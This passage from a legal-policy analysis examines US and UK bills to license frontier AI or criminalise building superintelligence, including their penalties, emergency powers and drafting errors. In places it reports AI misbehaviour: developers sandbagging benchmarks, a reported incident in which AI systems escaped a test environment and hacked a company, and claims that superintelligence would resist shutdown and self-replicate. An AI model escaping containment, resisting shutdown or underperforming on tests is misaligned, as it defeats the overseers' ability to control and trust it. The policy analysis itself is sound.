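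One reason to punish defiance of a refusal more severely is that a developer that has received an official decision about its own system cannot claim to have misunderstood the rules. But an experienced company that deliberately avoids applying is just as culpable. The drafters could fix this by making it a felony to knowingly train a high-concern system without a permit, whether or not the developer had applied, and keeping the misdemeanour for people who did not realise they needed one. The existing text would partly solve the problem during a declared emergency, because the government could order the unlicensed developer to stop and then prosecute any further work as a felony.

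The penalty for sabotaging a benchmark is also too low. Monthly test scores can determine whether a medium-concern system becomes a high-concern one, so a developer could avoid the permit process by deliberately making its system perform badly. Mowshowitz thinks this sabotage "has to be a felony". He also cannot see where the drafters would draw the line between a false application and a misleading one. Suppose a developer truthfully lists nine safety tests that its model passed but omits a tenth, in which the model gave useful help with a biological weapon. That omission could do as much harm as a lie.

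Existing law is in some respects harsher than these misdemeanours. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code allows up to five years in prison for knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency or concealing a material fact through a trick or scheme. A prosecutor might well use it against a developer who rigged a test or hid a bad result. The new felonies for lying would raise the maximum sentence well above five years, but the new misdemeanours would add little to existing law.

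Robins also thought the bill punished some potentially decisive violations too lightly, and a commenter on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a copy of Mowshowitz's post with readers' replies, wrote that some penalties seemed too weak.

### Harm that leads only to civil liability

Section 14 would impose a duty of care on developers and let both the government and private victims sue over damage that AI systems cause. Liability would be strict, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness, and joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties. Courts could add punitive damages. A developer could plead a genuine error in some cases, but could not escape liability by arguing that the system was open-source or that nobody had foreseen that it would act against its developers' intentions.

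A developer who held the right permits, told the agency the truth and took reasonable care could therefore owe large sums after an accident, but nobody would go to prison. Mowshowitz supports strict civil liability in principle but thinks this version probably goes too far.

The bill's treatment of medium-concern developers who fail to register is less clear. The crimes he describes do not include failing to register, but he says the bill has other enforcement rules, which seemed standard to him.

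### Emergency orders

Under section 16, the president could declare an emergency over an AI-related threat to national security. The government could then suspend permits, halt work on frontier AI, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. It could also take "any other actions" consistent with the Act that the agency's head considered necessary against an imminent major security risk.

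Mowshowitz writes that an emergency declaration could last up to a year and a longer one would need Congress. Green-Lowe says the emergency powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval, and that Chilson wrongly put the period at six months. The two accounts are compatible if the agency could act alone for two months and the president could then extend the emergency.

Mowshowitz is uneasy about the emergency powers, because a government that can set aside normal rules in an emergency has a motive to declare one. He supports them anyway because he thinks officials who believed an AI system was about to cause a catastrophe would try to stop it whether or not a statute allowed it, and he prefers a power that Congress has written down. He invites critics to propose a better way to stop a dangerous project at short notice. This is a good argument for letting the government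 halt a project, but it doesn't justify the vague final clause. Disobeying an emergency order is a felony, so that clause would let officials decide, after declaring an emergency, what people could go to prison for.

Congress can sometimes bar a developer charged with defying an order from arguing at trial that the order was unlawful. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld convictions for selling beef above a wartime price limit, even though the defendants could not challenge the limit at trial, because Congress had given them a separate procedure for doing so. An emergency AI law would need an equally clear procedure for challenging orders, and a fast one, because a company might lose its weights or chips within hours.

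The section numbers also need correcting. Section 6(h) protects "the emergency powers granted by Section 11", but section 11 is about appeals.

### The agency's power to change the rules

Like the technical body in the 2025 treaty drafts, the agency could change the scope of a crime by moving a threshold or rewriting a definition. This is lawful in principle. In *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of shepherds who grazed sheep on a forest reserve without the permit required by the Secretary of Agriculture's rules. Congress had made it a crime to break those rules and had set the penalty itself.

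Section 6 of the model bill gives the agency unusual freedom in using this power. As Mowshowitz explains, major federal rules normally take effect only after a 60-day wait, which gives Congress time to review them. The agency could skip the wait if it judged that delay would increase a major security risk. If Congress rejected a rule, the agency could issue another that changed one important threshold or consequence by at least 20%, and it would legally count as a different rule. Courts could set aside a stricter definition only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk or that the agency had exceeded its authority.

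Mowshowitz defends the faster timetable but wants to delete the 20% provision, which he calls "shenanigans". A commenter on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* is more critical and describes section 6 as a one-way ratchet because the agency can make permits harder to get almost at will but must justify making them easier. The commenter counts at least 50 provisions with no precedent in federal law and expects enforcing so many at once to do more harm than good.

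Chilson called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had ever read. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an unconstitutional system of "prior restraint", meaning that people would need government permission to speak. Mowshowitz dismisses this as what Cato says about every such bill, but the objection deserves a better answer, at least as it applies to publishing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Model weights are not source code, and courts might treat them differently, but a developer charged with releasing weights without a permit would certainly raise the objection. It is much weaker against permits for chips or large training runs.

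The bill also asks courts to amend any part they find unconstitutional, instead of striking it down, so that it still reduces major security risks as far as the Constitution permits. Mowshowitz likes this idea, but it would work badly for the crimes in section 15. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812) that federal courts cannot create crimes, because that is the job of Congress. If a judge rewrote one of the felonies because it was too vague, that would come close to creating a new crime, and the defendant on trial could not have known about the new wording when he acted.

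### The 2025 version

Congress did not act quickly on the 2024 bill. In July 2024, the Center for AI Policy turned to narrower measures on cybersecurity, emergency preparedness and whistleblowers in *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan*. The Center said that the election year and a short congressional calendar made major legislation difficult.

The group returned to licensing in April 2025 with the Responsible AI Act. In its announcement, the Center for AI Policy (2025) emphasised the bill's narrower scope and larger role for private auditors. A developer would first have to convince independent auditors that its safeguards were enough to prevent a catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit, require more safeguards if it saw fit, and decide whether to issue a deployment permit.

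| Provision | 2024 bill | 2025 bill, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Duties from 10^24 FLOP; permits for high-concern systems | The largest general-purpose systems; exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training |
| Narrow AI | Short application form | Exempt if it has limited applications |
| Permits | Hardware, training, weights and deployment | Deployment |
| Who checks safety | Panels of three officials, with private technical help | Independent auditors, then the agency |
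| Data centres | Hardware permits and monitoring of AI chips | Minimum standards for physical security, cybersecurity and checks on customers |
| Civil liability | Strict liability with punitive damages | A standard of care and a framework for damages |
| Crimes | Felonies and misdemeanours in section 15 | None mentioned |
| Emergencies | Presidential declaration; orders to halt work or seize weights | Set procedures for intervention, with compensation for innocent parties |

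The new threshold would exempt many developers. An American model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 would be at least medium-concern under the 2024 bill. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at under $6 million, excluding earlier research and the purchase of chips. Even if the true cost were many times higher, such a developer would be far below the $1 billion threshold. The change addresses Mowshowitz's complaint that 10^24 was too low, but the law would miss capable systems that are trained cheaply. A law based on spending would also have to define which costs count. If it excluded salaries and failed experiments, a company near the limit could reclassify spending to stay under it.

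Private audits could help an agency that lacks expert staff, a problem the 2024 bill allows for by covering the possibility that panels miss their 60-day deadline. But audits also create a risk of conflicts of interest if developers choose and pay their own auditors, since auditors known for strictness may lose clients. A statute could reduce this risk by having the agency assign auditors. It would also need to specify what happens to an auditor who knowingly certifies an unsafe system.

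The 2024 bill would require a permit for training, which would let officials intervene before a system exists. If developers needed a permit only for deployment, a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without committing the offence of unlicensed deployment, and thieves could steal the weights before auditors finished their review.

The 2025 bill makes less progress on Mowshowitz's other objections. He wanted clearer requirements in advance, but the new agency could still demand additional safeguards after a successful audit. An experienced political adviser he consulted thought it a serious mistake to create a new agency instead of using an existing one, and the 2025 bill still creates one. Compensation improves the emergency powers because a cloud company that loses money by obeying a shutdown order would have less reason to resist it.

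The Center did not say in the announcement whether it had kept the felonies in the bill or corrected the lighter penalty for developers who never apply. It listed "civil and criminal liability" among the bill's main provisions in its 2024 release, but mentioned only "liability reform" in its 2025 release. The Center may have changed the bill, or only how it presented the bill to Congress.

### Two plans without statutory text

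The Gladstone action plan of 2024 closely resembles the Center's first bill. Gladstone AI, a small American company, wrote the plan under a State Department contract, but the plan does not represent government policy. It recommended a regulatory agency with power to license AI development and deployment, along with civil and criminal liability and emergency powers. It also suggested that the government consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison for violators.

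The plan makes recommendations but does not draft offences. On 11 March 2024, the day the plan became public, the Center for AI Policy offered its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) as the legislation corresponding to the fourth of the plan's "lines of effort". The Center praised Gladstone for consulting more than 45 government offices, non-profits and AI laboratories, but said it did not agree with every suggestion in the 284-page document.

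ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, also from 2024, is a broader plan whose first goal is to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. A related ControlAI brief for American policymakers proposed a regulator with a three-tiered licensing system, which would check frontier models before, during and after development. The regulator would also prohibit capabilities including unauthorised replication, escape from a controlled environment and autonomous self-improvement.

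These are also policy proposals, and a legislature would have to make further choices to turn them into crimes. For instance, if a developer's model unexpectedly learned to copy itself to other computers, it would have to decide whether the developer had committed a crime immediately or only if it kept the model running after finding out. ControlAI later made choices of this kind in its 2026 British draft.

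### Pressure without a licensing law

Federal policy in 2026 relies on voluntary review instead of a licence. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains that the executive order of 2 June lets developers give the government up to 30 days to review certain advanced models before release. The Sanders–Casar bill would instead require a federal charter.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the review is voluntary in name only and amounts to licensing in practice. It points to June 2026, when the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access.

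Wilfully violating US export controls is also a crime, punishable under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. American officials can therefore already threaten an AI developer with a prison sentence close to the longest in the Center's 2024 bill. Export controls do not provide the published criteria, 60-day deadline and appeals board that the bill would give applicants.

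## The UK bill with life imprisonment for developing superintelligence

The British *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make developing superintelligence in the United Kingdom a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Unlike the Center for AI Policy's bills, under which a developer could apply for a permit, it would not let anyone get permission to build superintelligence. The maximum sentence would also be life imprisonment for some work far short of superintelligence, including research in which AI systems improve other AI systems with little human direction.

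ControlAI published the bill the day before Sobel was due to present it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which, as Stan explains, lets a backbench MP make a short case for a new law. The MP needs only a title at first and can supply the full text later. Parliament lists the bill as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, without the word "Security". Pinsent Masons quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence as referring to a system's "capability", where ControlAI's May 2026 draft has "capabilities". Neither difference affects what the bill would make a crime. Parliament's printed text may number or word some of the May draft's 42 sections differently.

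### What counts as superintelligence

Section 3 of the May draft defines an ASI system as one that can endanger national security by overcoming the police, the armed forces or other authorities, even if it has not yet done any damage. The definition does not compare the system's intelligence with a human's. Section 2 defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance, which includes today's chatbots.

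The definition does not require autonomy. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an earlier proposal by Sobel, which covered systems that could act autonomously to compromise national security, as well as escape human oversight and upset international stability. Under the newer definition, a system that acted only on instructions could still qualify if its owner could use it to disable the police. This extension is sensible because an obedient system could be very dangerous if people planning a coup controlled it. But it takes the ban beyond the loss of human control, the danger Sobel usually describes.

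The ban would also apply to the state, because Parts 2 and 3 of the draft bind the Crown. There is no exemption for military research.

### The precursors

The draft covers three kinds of ASI precursor: resources, skills and accelerants. Compute is the only resource the Home Secretary would have to specify. Compute suppliers could be required to record who their customers are, how much compute each customer uses and for what purpose, and any supplier would have to report a suspicion that a customer was using it for an offence.

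Precursor skills are abilities of an AI system that suggest it is getting close to superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to specify four of them in regulations:

- breaking into computer networks;
- manipulating people into seriously harmful actions;
- acquiring enough money or credit to pay for infrastructure, staff or other resources;
- developing or obtaining dangerous technologies, such as biological weapons or armed drones.

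A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it independently, meaning that people do little more than give nominal approval or carry out its instructions. The definition of manipulation excludes conduct protected by the right to free expression, so a system would not count as having that skill just because it was good at persuading people to join a lawful protest.

An accelerant is a research objective that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The Home Secretary would have to specify automated AI research and development, including the design of AI chips, as an accelerant. For this accelerant, the AI must act with "material autonomy", which it does if it influences the aims or methods of the research and no human has specified or approved them before each important stage. A laboratory could therefore let AI systems write code and run experiments, provided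 that people approved the plan before every important stage. It would need good records of those approvals.

The rules on skills and accelerants depend on regulations, and the draft sets no deadline for the regulations that define precursors. The Act would come into force three months after Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval. If the regulations were not ready by then, the ban on superintelligence would still apply, but the rules on skills and accelerants would lack the definitions they need.

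### Developing superintelligence or helping to develop it

Section 7 makes it an offence to engage intentionally in activities designed to develop an ASI system or to facilitate its development. Under section 7(2), activities designed to facilitate development include those designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill. This widens the offence because a prosecutor would not have to show that the defendant wanted to build superintelligence, only that the work aimed at a material improvement in one of the listed skills.

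A cybersecurity company might train a model to break into its clients' networks, with their consent, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The company would want the model to work without supervision, and such a model could also break into networks without consent. Read literally, section 7 would expose the company's managers to a life sentence for making the model much better at this work. The authorities might never bring such a case, but people in a lawful industry should not have to rely on that.

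The managers could not defend themselves by pointing to the benefits of their work. Section 7(3) excludes three defences to a charge of intentional development:

- that the activities were meant to produce benefits of any kind;
- that the developer followed a voluntary code or its own commitments on safety;
- that the work was a sideline to research for other purposes.

The second exclusion matters most to the large AI companies, which publish their own policies for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the draft, a company could follow its policy fully and still be guilty. The exclusion is consistent with a total ban on superintelligence, since ControlAI does not believe that any company knows how to make superintelligence safe. It is harder to justify for precursor skills, because good safeguards can reduce the chance that a model skilled at hacking harms anyone.

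### How a prosecutor could prove recklessness

For the reckless version of the section 7 offence, the prosecution has to prove that there was a substantial risk and that the defendant responded to it unreasonably. Section 8 makes both easier to prove:

1. The prosecutor shows that an AI system became materially better at a precursor skill and that the defendant's work had a material connection with the improvement. The court then presumes that there was a substantial risk.
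2. The prosecutor shows that the defendant was breaking one of the government's rules on precautions at the time, and that the breach had a material connection with the risk.
3. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, the breach is enough to establish reckless disregard.

Suppose the rules require developers to filter hacking manuals out of their training data. A developer skips the filter for one large batch to save time, and the finished model is much better at breaking into networks. Skipping the filter is an offence under section 13, which the draft punishes only with a fine. Because the model improved, the same decision could also support a charge under section 7, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

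The court must also consider other evidence, such as whether the developer could have foreseen the risk and whether it ignored warnings or test results. It must take account of any additional precautions, but only so far as they were meant to prevent superintelligence from being developed. An additional filter on training data would count in the developer's favour, but a secure facility for containing a superintelligent system would not, because it would only manage a danger the developer had already created.

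If a developer followed every rule and its model improved unexpectedly, the court would still presume a substantial risk, but the prosecution would have to prove that the developer had responded to that risk unreasonably.

The draft does not say whether a defendant can rebut the presumption of substantial risk. The rule on breached precautions applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", but the presumption lacks those words, so a prosecutor could argue that the omission was deliberate and the presumption is final. A court would probably disagree, because the Human Rights Act requires judges to read statutes, where possible, in a way that respects the presumption of innocence. In *R v Lambert* (2001), where the maximum sentence was also life, a man caught with cocaine said he did not know what was in his bag, and the statute required him to prove this. Most of the judges in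 the House of Lords, then the highest court, thought the statute should be read as requiring him only to raise some evidence, after which the prosecution would have to disprove his account.

### The other offences

Section 9 forbids intentionally deploying or operating an ASI system but does not specify whether the defendant must know that the system is superintelligent. British courts normally presume that Parliament intends a serious crime to require a guilty mind. The House of Lords held this in *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), when it quashed the conviction of a teacher whose tenants had smoked cannabis without her knowledge. A business that unknowingly used a superintelligent system would therefore probably be innocent. The offence does not cover recklessness, so a customer who suspected that the system was superintelligent and did not ask would be difficult to convict. The developer could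 still face a charge under section 7.

Section 14, on pursuing an accelerant, adds little, because the same activities already count as facilitating superintelligence under section 7. A prosecutor could bring charges under either section, and the maximum sentence would be the same.

Section 13 is the part of the draft most like ordinary safety regulation. The Home Secretary must prescribe precautions for developers, including filters for training data and training methods that do not reward the precursor skills. The Home Secretary must first explain to Parliament which threats the precautions address, how each would work, and why they go no further than necessary. This explanation must be reviewed at least every six months, and the burden on developers must be proportionate to the risk. These requirements are good safeguards against arbitrary rules, but meeting them would be a lot of work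 for the Home Office, which would have to keep up with the leading companies' training methods.

Section 19 punishes people who give false or misleading information, or who destroy, alter or conceal records, to hide something from the authorities. It covers only information under sections 12 and 13, which deal with computing suppliers and precautions. Section 19 might not cover lying to an inspector about a superintelligence project, though a prosecutor could charge the liar with obstructing the inspector.

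### Inspections and orders to stop

Section 25 lets inspectors, without a warrant, enter business premises at a reasonable time, copy records, demand explanations and test AI systems. They can forbid the company from watching the tests or keeping the detailed results, presumably so that it cannot train its model to pass next time. The Home Secretary can authorise an inspection of anyone with duties under the monitoring rules, or anyone reasonably suspected of an offence under section 7 or 14.

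Inspectors' power to demand explanations could cause problems in a later trial. Section 37 allows prosecutors to use information from inspections, and the bill makes no exception for answers that people were required to give. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found that Ernest Saunders, a former head of the brewer Guinness, had been denied a fair trial because prosecutors relied on answers he was legally required to give to government inspectors. The bill could avoid this problem by barring the use of such answers against the person who gave them, except in a prosecution for lying.

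The Home Secretary could also issue three kinds of order. A preservation notice requires someone to keep data or equipment unchanged. A suspension notice requires someone to stop an activity that could contribute to superintelligence, if the Home Secretary reasonably believes the person has broken the law or is likely to. An emergency direction does not require a breach of the law. It lasts for up to six months, and the Home Secretary can renew it after giving Parliament reasons.

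The draft sets no maximum length for a suspension notice and gives nobody a right to appeal against any of these orders. A company could ask the High Court to review an order, and a person charged with disobeying one could probably argue at trial that it was unlawful. The House of Lords allowed a defence of that kind in *Boddington v British Transport Police* (1998). A developer who was sure that an order was unlawful would still be taking a serious risk by ignoring it.

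### Prison terms

| Section | Conduct | Mental element | Maximum for an individual | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Developing superintelligence or facilitating its development | Intention or reckless disregard | Life | The greater of £18 million and 10% of worldwide turnover, plus daily fines |
| 9 | Deploying or operating superintelligence | Intention | Life | As for section 7 |
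| 14 | Pursuing an accelerant | Intention | Life, through section 18 | As for section 7 |
| 13 | Failing to take prescribed precautions | None, but a reasonable excuse is a defence | A fine, at a level the Home Secretary would set | As for an individual |
| 19 | Giving false information or hiding records | Intention to conceal | 2 years, a fine, or both | A fine |
| 30 | Defying an inspector, notice or direction | None, but a reasonable excuse is a defence; obstruction requires intention | 2 years, a fine, or both | A fine |

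Life imprisonment is the maximum sentence, and the draft sets no minimum, so a judge could give a junior researcher a much shorter one. Under section 17, the court must consider the offender's role and seniority, any steps they took to reduce the risk, and whether they cooperated with the authorities. A voluntary safety policy could therefore shorten a sentence but could not prevent a conviction.

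The maximum sentence for defying an emergency direction would be two years, which is surprisingly low given that the Home Secretary would issue one when a system appeared to be approaching a dangerous level. If a manager kept the system running, prosecutors could seek a longer sentence by also charging the manager with reckless development, but they would then have to prove more.

### How large a company's fine could be

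For offences under sections 7, 9 and 14, a company's maximum fine is whichever is greater, £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous business year. The Online Safety Act 2023 uses the same two figures for civil penalties against internet companies. If *T* is the company's annual turnover, the maximum is:

maximum fine = max(£18 million, 0.10 × *T*)

The fixed sum of £18 million applies when turnover is below £180 million, and 10% of turnover applies above that. If the offence continues, the court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover (0.05 × *T* ÷ 365).

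| Annual turnover | 10% of turnover | Maximum main fine | Maximum daily fine | Total after 365 days of daily fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million | £10 million | £18 million | About £13,700 | £23 million |
| £180 million | £18 million | £18 million | About £24,700 | £27 million |
| £5 billion | £500 million | £500 million | About £685,000 | £750 million |

The main fine could reach 18% of turnover for the smaller company, but no more than 10% for the larger one. A full year of daily fines would add only 5% of turnover.

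Turnover is a poor basis for fining some AI companies. A research company with £1 billion from investors and nothing to sell has no turnover, so its main fine could not exceed £18 million, less than 2% of its money, and its daily fine would be zero. The draft also uses the turnover of the "person" who commits the offence. If that person is a British subsidiary with sales of £100 million, the maximum is £18 million even if its parent earns many billions. Prosecutors would have to convict the parent to obtain a larger fine. Parliament could fix both problems by using the turnover of the whole group and letting courts consider a company's assets or its spending on the project.

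Forfeiture could cost a developer more than the fine. After a conviction under Part 2, the court must order the offender to hand over anything relevant to the crime, including model weights, training data, source code and hardware, and then order its destruction unless investigators need it. Destroying the weights makes sense because anyone who kept a copy could continue the project, but destroying the hardware is wasteful because hospitals or universities could use the same chips. The draft also doesn't protect innocent owners. If a developer rented chips from a cloud provider that knew nothing about the project, the court would apparently still have to order the chips destroyed. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 gives owners a chance to object before a court orders forfeiture, and this bill could do the same.

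### Drafting faults that affect the penalties

The most serious fault is in section 20, which attaches the fine for breaking the precaution rules to section 13(7), although the offence is in section 13(9). In *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000), the House of Lords said that judges may correct an obvious drafting mistake if they are sure what Parliament meant to say, but warned that they may have to read criminal statutes more strictly. Even if section 20 were corrected, the Home Secretary would still have to set the amount and percentage of the fine.

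Section 18 has a similar but less harmful error. It refers to section 14(1), but section 14 has no subsections. The reference could only mean one offence, so a court could easily correct it, and prosecutors could avoid the problem by charging the same conduct under section 7.

The bill twice makes it a crime to obstruct an inspector or disobey an emergency direction. Sections 25(8) and 29(7) attach no penalty, while section 30 sets a maximum of two years. A prosecutor who charged someone under section 25(8) or 29(7) would have no stated sentence to ask for.

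An error in section 6 could let the Home Secretary create a crime with a possible life sentence without a vote in either House of Parliament. The Home Secretary can add new accelerants by regulation, and intentionally pursuing any of them would carry a maximum sentence of life. The bill seems meant to require both Houses to approve each addition, but the subsection requiring approval refers to itself instead of to the power to add accelerants. Read literally, the bill would leave these regulations under the default procedure, in which they stand unless one of the Houses votes against them.

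The bill also leaves unclear how many fines a continuing offence could lead to. Section 10 treats someone who continues an activity as committing the offence again each day. If each day were a separate crime with its own maximum fine of 10% of turnover, ten days of work could cost a company a whole year's turnover. The separate daily fine in section 17 suggests that the drafters did not intend this, and the bill should rule it out explicitly.

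### Individual employees and the three-part defence

Section 22 extends liability to people who are partly responsible for a company's offence or contribute to it, which goes further than British safety law usually does. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, for example, a director or manager is liable for the company's offence only if they consented to it, knowingly let it happen, or caused it by neglect. Section 22 has no seniority requirement, so it could apply to a contractor who labels data or a technician who maintains the chips.

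To use the defence, an individual must prove three things: that they did not intend to take part, that they could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Suppose an engineer builds a tool for sorting training data and her employer secretly uses it in a superintelligence project. She easily satisfies the first part, but she might fail the second if colleagues had discussed the project on a channel she could read. The third part is odd if she had no reason for suspicion, because it is unclear what steps she should have taken. A court would probably find that she had few or no reasonable steps to take. It would be fairer to acquit anyone who neither knew nor had reason to know, and to require precautions only from managers.

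The broad wording serves ControlAI's purpose in one way, because engineers who could share responsibility for a crime that carries a life sentence have a strong reason to ask what their work is for, and to leave if they object.

### Self-reporting and whistleblowers

Section 23 requires the Home Secretary to create a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution does not stop people from reporting accidents. For example, a developer whose model unexpectedly becomes good at hacking has useful information for the government, but reporting it would give prosecutors the evidence of improvement from which a court presumes a substantial risk. People who report accidents would be protected only if they had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offence. The scheme must also reduce the liability of people who help the authorities investigate someone else's offence, if they come forward before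 they are under investigation themselves.

Section 24 requires a separate scheme for whistleblowers, with secure and anonymous ways of contacting law enforcement. The Home Secretary would have to apply existing employment protections and make retaliation a crime. Whistleblowers would also receive immunity if they acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches.

The wording of the immunity could defeat its purpose. It covers prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4, but the offences of developing superintelligence and pursuing accelerants are in Parts 2 and 3. Read literally, it would protect an engineer who reported her employer's secret project from a charge of hiding records, which carries a maximum of two years, but not from a charge of developing superintelligence, which carries a maximum of life. She could argue that her liability arises through section 22, which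 is in Part 4, but relying on that would be risky. Changing "this Part" to "this Act" would solve the problem.

The offences would take effect three months after Royal Assent, but the Home Secretary would have six months to set up both schemes. For up to three months, people could face life imprisonment without the protections meant to encourage them to come forward. The offences should not take effect until the schemes are ready.

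### The case for a criminal ban

Sobel presents superintelligence as a threat to national security. In *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published in The House, he argued that nobody would control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. He said such a system would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself, so he regards it as a hostile actor that would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. His main evidence was a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's systems escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He also cited Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the government's AI Security Institute, who thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet. Pinsent Masons reports that Sobel told the Commons superintelligence was comparable to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

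The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that current systems can escape controls and cause damage, but weaker evidence that a future system could overpower the state. That claim also depends on how quickly capabilities will grow and whether defences will keep up.

Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* explains why ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence rather than just slow its development. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for "pacing" AI. Miotti replies that slowing down would do nothing about the threat, because the companies would still build a system that no human can control. This is too strong, since a slower pace would give researchers more time to learn how to control such a system. But he is right that a criminal ban sets a stopping point, which a promise to slow down does not. He says ControlAI has shared with US congressional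 offices a draft bill that would leave companies free to develop other AI for defence and economic competitiveness.

These arguments support a ban more directly than they support life imprisonment, and Sobel's article does not mention prison. The penalty is consistent with the Biological Weapons Act 1974 and the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which also allow life sentences for developing weapons that could kill large numbers of people. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Sobel believes, the same maximum sentence is reasonable for someone who knowingly builds it, but much less so for someone who improves a precursor skill for a peaceful purpose.

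The ban also has no end date. Irving advised against building superintelligence "yet", but the draft would keep a system illegal if it had the power to defeat the authorities, even if people had learned to control it safely. Parliament would have to change the law before anyone could legally build such a system.

### The government's response

The government's most detailed objection was to a related proposal. In September 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a legal power to shut down a malfunctioning AI model in an emergency, much like the emergency directions in ControlAI's draft. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), a government spokesperson replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson added that companies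 are responsible for developing their products safely. Officials said any further measures would have to be proportionate.

The best argument against a ban in Britain alone is that a superintelligence built in California or Beijing could harm people in Britain whatever British law said, and the bill would not punish work carried out wholly abroad. Sobel concedes that his bill may not produce an international agreement by itself. The bill would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban and, at least once every six months, to hold a ministerial meeting with other governments and rehearse plans for a superintelligence emergency.

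The government's objection is less persuasive against an emergency power to shut down systems in British data centres. Such a power could stop a dangerous system running in Britain, even though it would not stop a foreign project, and ministers gave no good reason to do without it.

Parliamentary procedure also counts against the bill. Its second reading was set for 13 November, a Friday, when the Commons gives priority to bills from MPs who have won a place in an annual ballot. If time runs out before the House reaches a Ten Minute Rule bill, a single MP can block it by calling out an objection. Bills that the government opposes rarely survive this, and any that have not passed by the end of the parliamentary session lapse. ControlAI's supporters had some success outside the chamber. Stan notes that the signatories of the September letter to the prime minister included 15 former ministers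 and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

By the end of November, Burnham was describing the danger much as Sobel did. He told a committee of MPs that the AI Security Institute believed, but was not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He was especially worried about AI that builds better AI without human involvement, the research that section 14 would criminalise.

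Burnham's proposed response was much milder. 10 Downing Street describes his four guardrails as follows: AI should do what people want and let them step in when it goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve the public good. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with testing. He hopes the G20 will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027. That will be difficult without the United States, because President Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

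## The US bill to ban superintelligence with up to 20 years in prison

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it a federal crime to build superintelligence, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, compared with a maximum of life in the British bill. It would also pause work on the largest AI systems and create a cabinet department to decide which companies could resume it.

The bill brings to Congress demands that campaigners have made since 2023. Sen. Bernie Sanders had already used them to justify an earlier proposal to halt data centre construction. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by his office, he cited a 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The new bill goes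 further because its ban on superintelligence has no end date.

Neither sponsor's press release credits an outside group with drafting the bill. A week before introducing it, Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference on AI legislation, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some employees of the companies the bill would restrict have endorsed it, including OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe and Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz, who said he was not speaking for his employer, according to the Los Angeles Times.

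### Four prohibitions

| Rule | Systems covered | Forbidden conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing them |
| Ban on precursor characteristics | Systems with any one of six listed traits | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying them, even inside a company |
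| Pause | Systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | Developing them before the new department is ready |
| Charter and approval | The same large systems, after the pause | Building or selling them without a charter, or deploying a model without approval |

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. They dropped systems that only match human performance and, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), replaced "a broad range of domains or tasks" with most domains or tasks. The early summary by Sanders and Casar also covered any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level, but that phrase appears in neither Stan's account nor the release of 23 September.

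Suppose a company trains a model that outperforms people at most tasks, then adds filters that make it refuse half of them. Under the early wording, the model would clearly count as superintelligence if an engineer could easily remove the filters. Under the later wording, the company could argue that the product it sells does not exceed human performance in most domains, though a court might still consider what the underlying model can do.

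In the early summary, a system qualified under the second part of the definition if it could disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The later release added the destruction of humanity and dropped "undermining". This is an improvement, because critics could accuse almost any system that can spread propaganda of undermining a government.

### The ban on precursor characteristics

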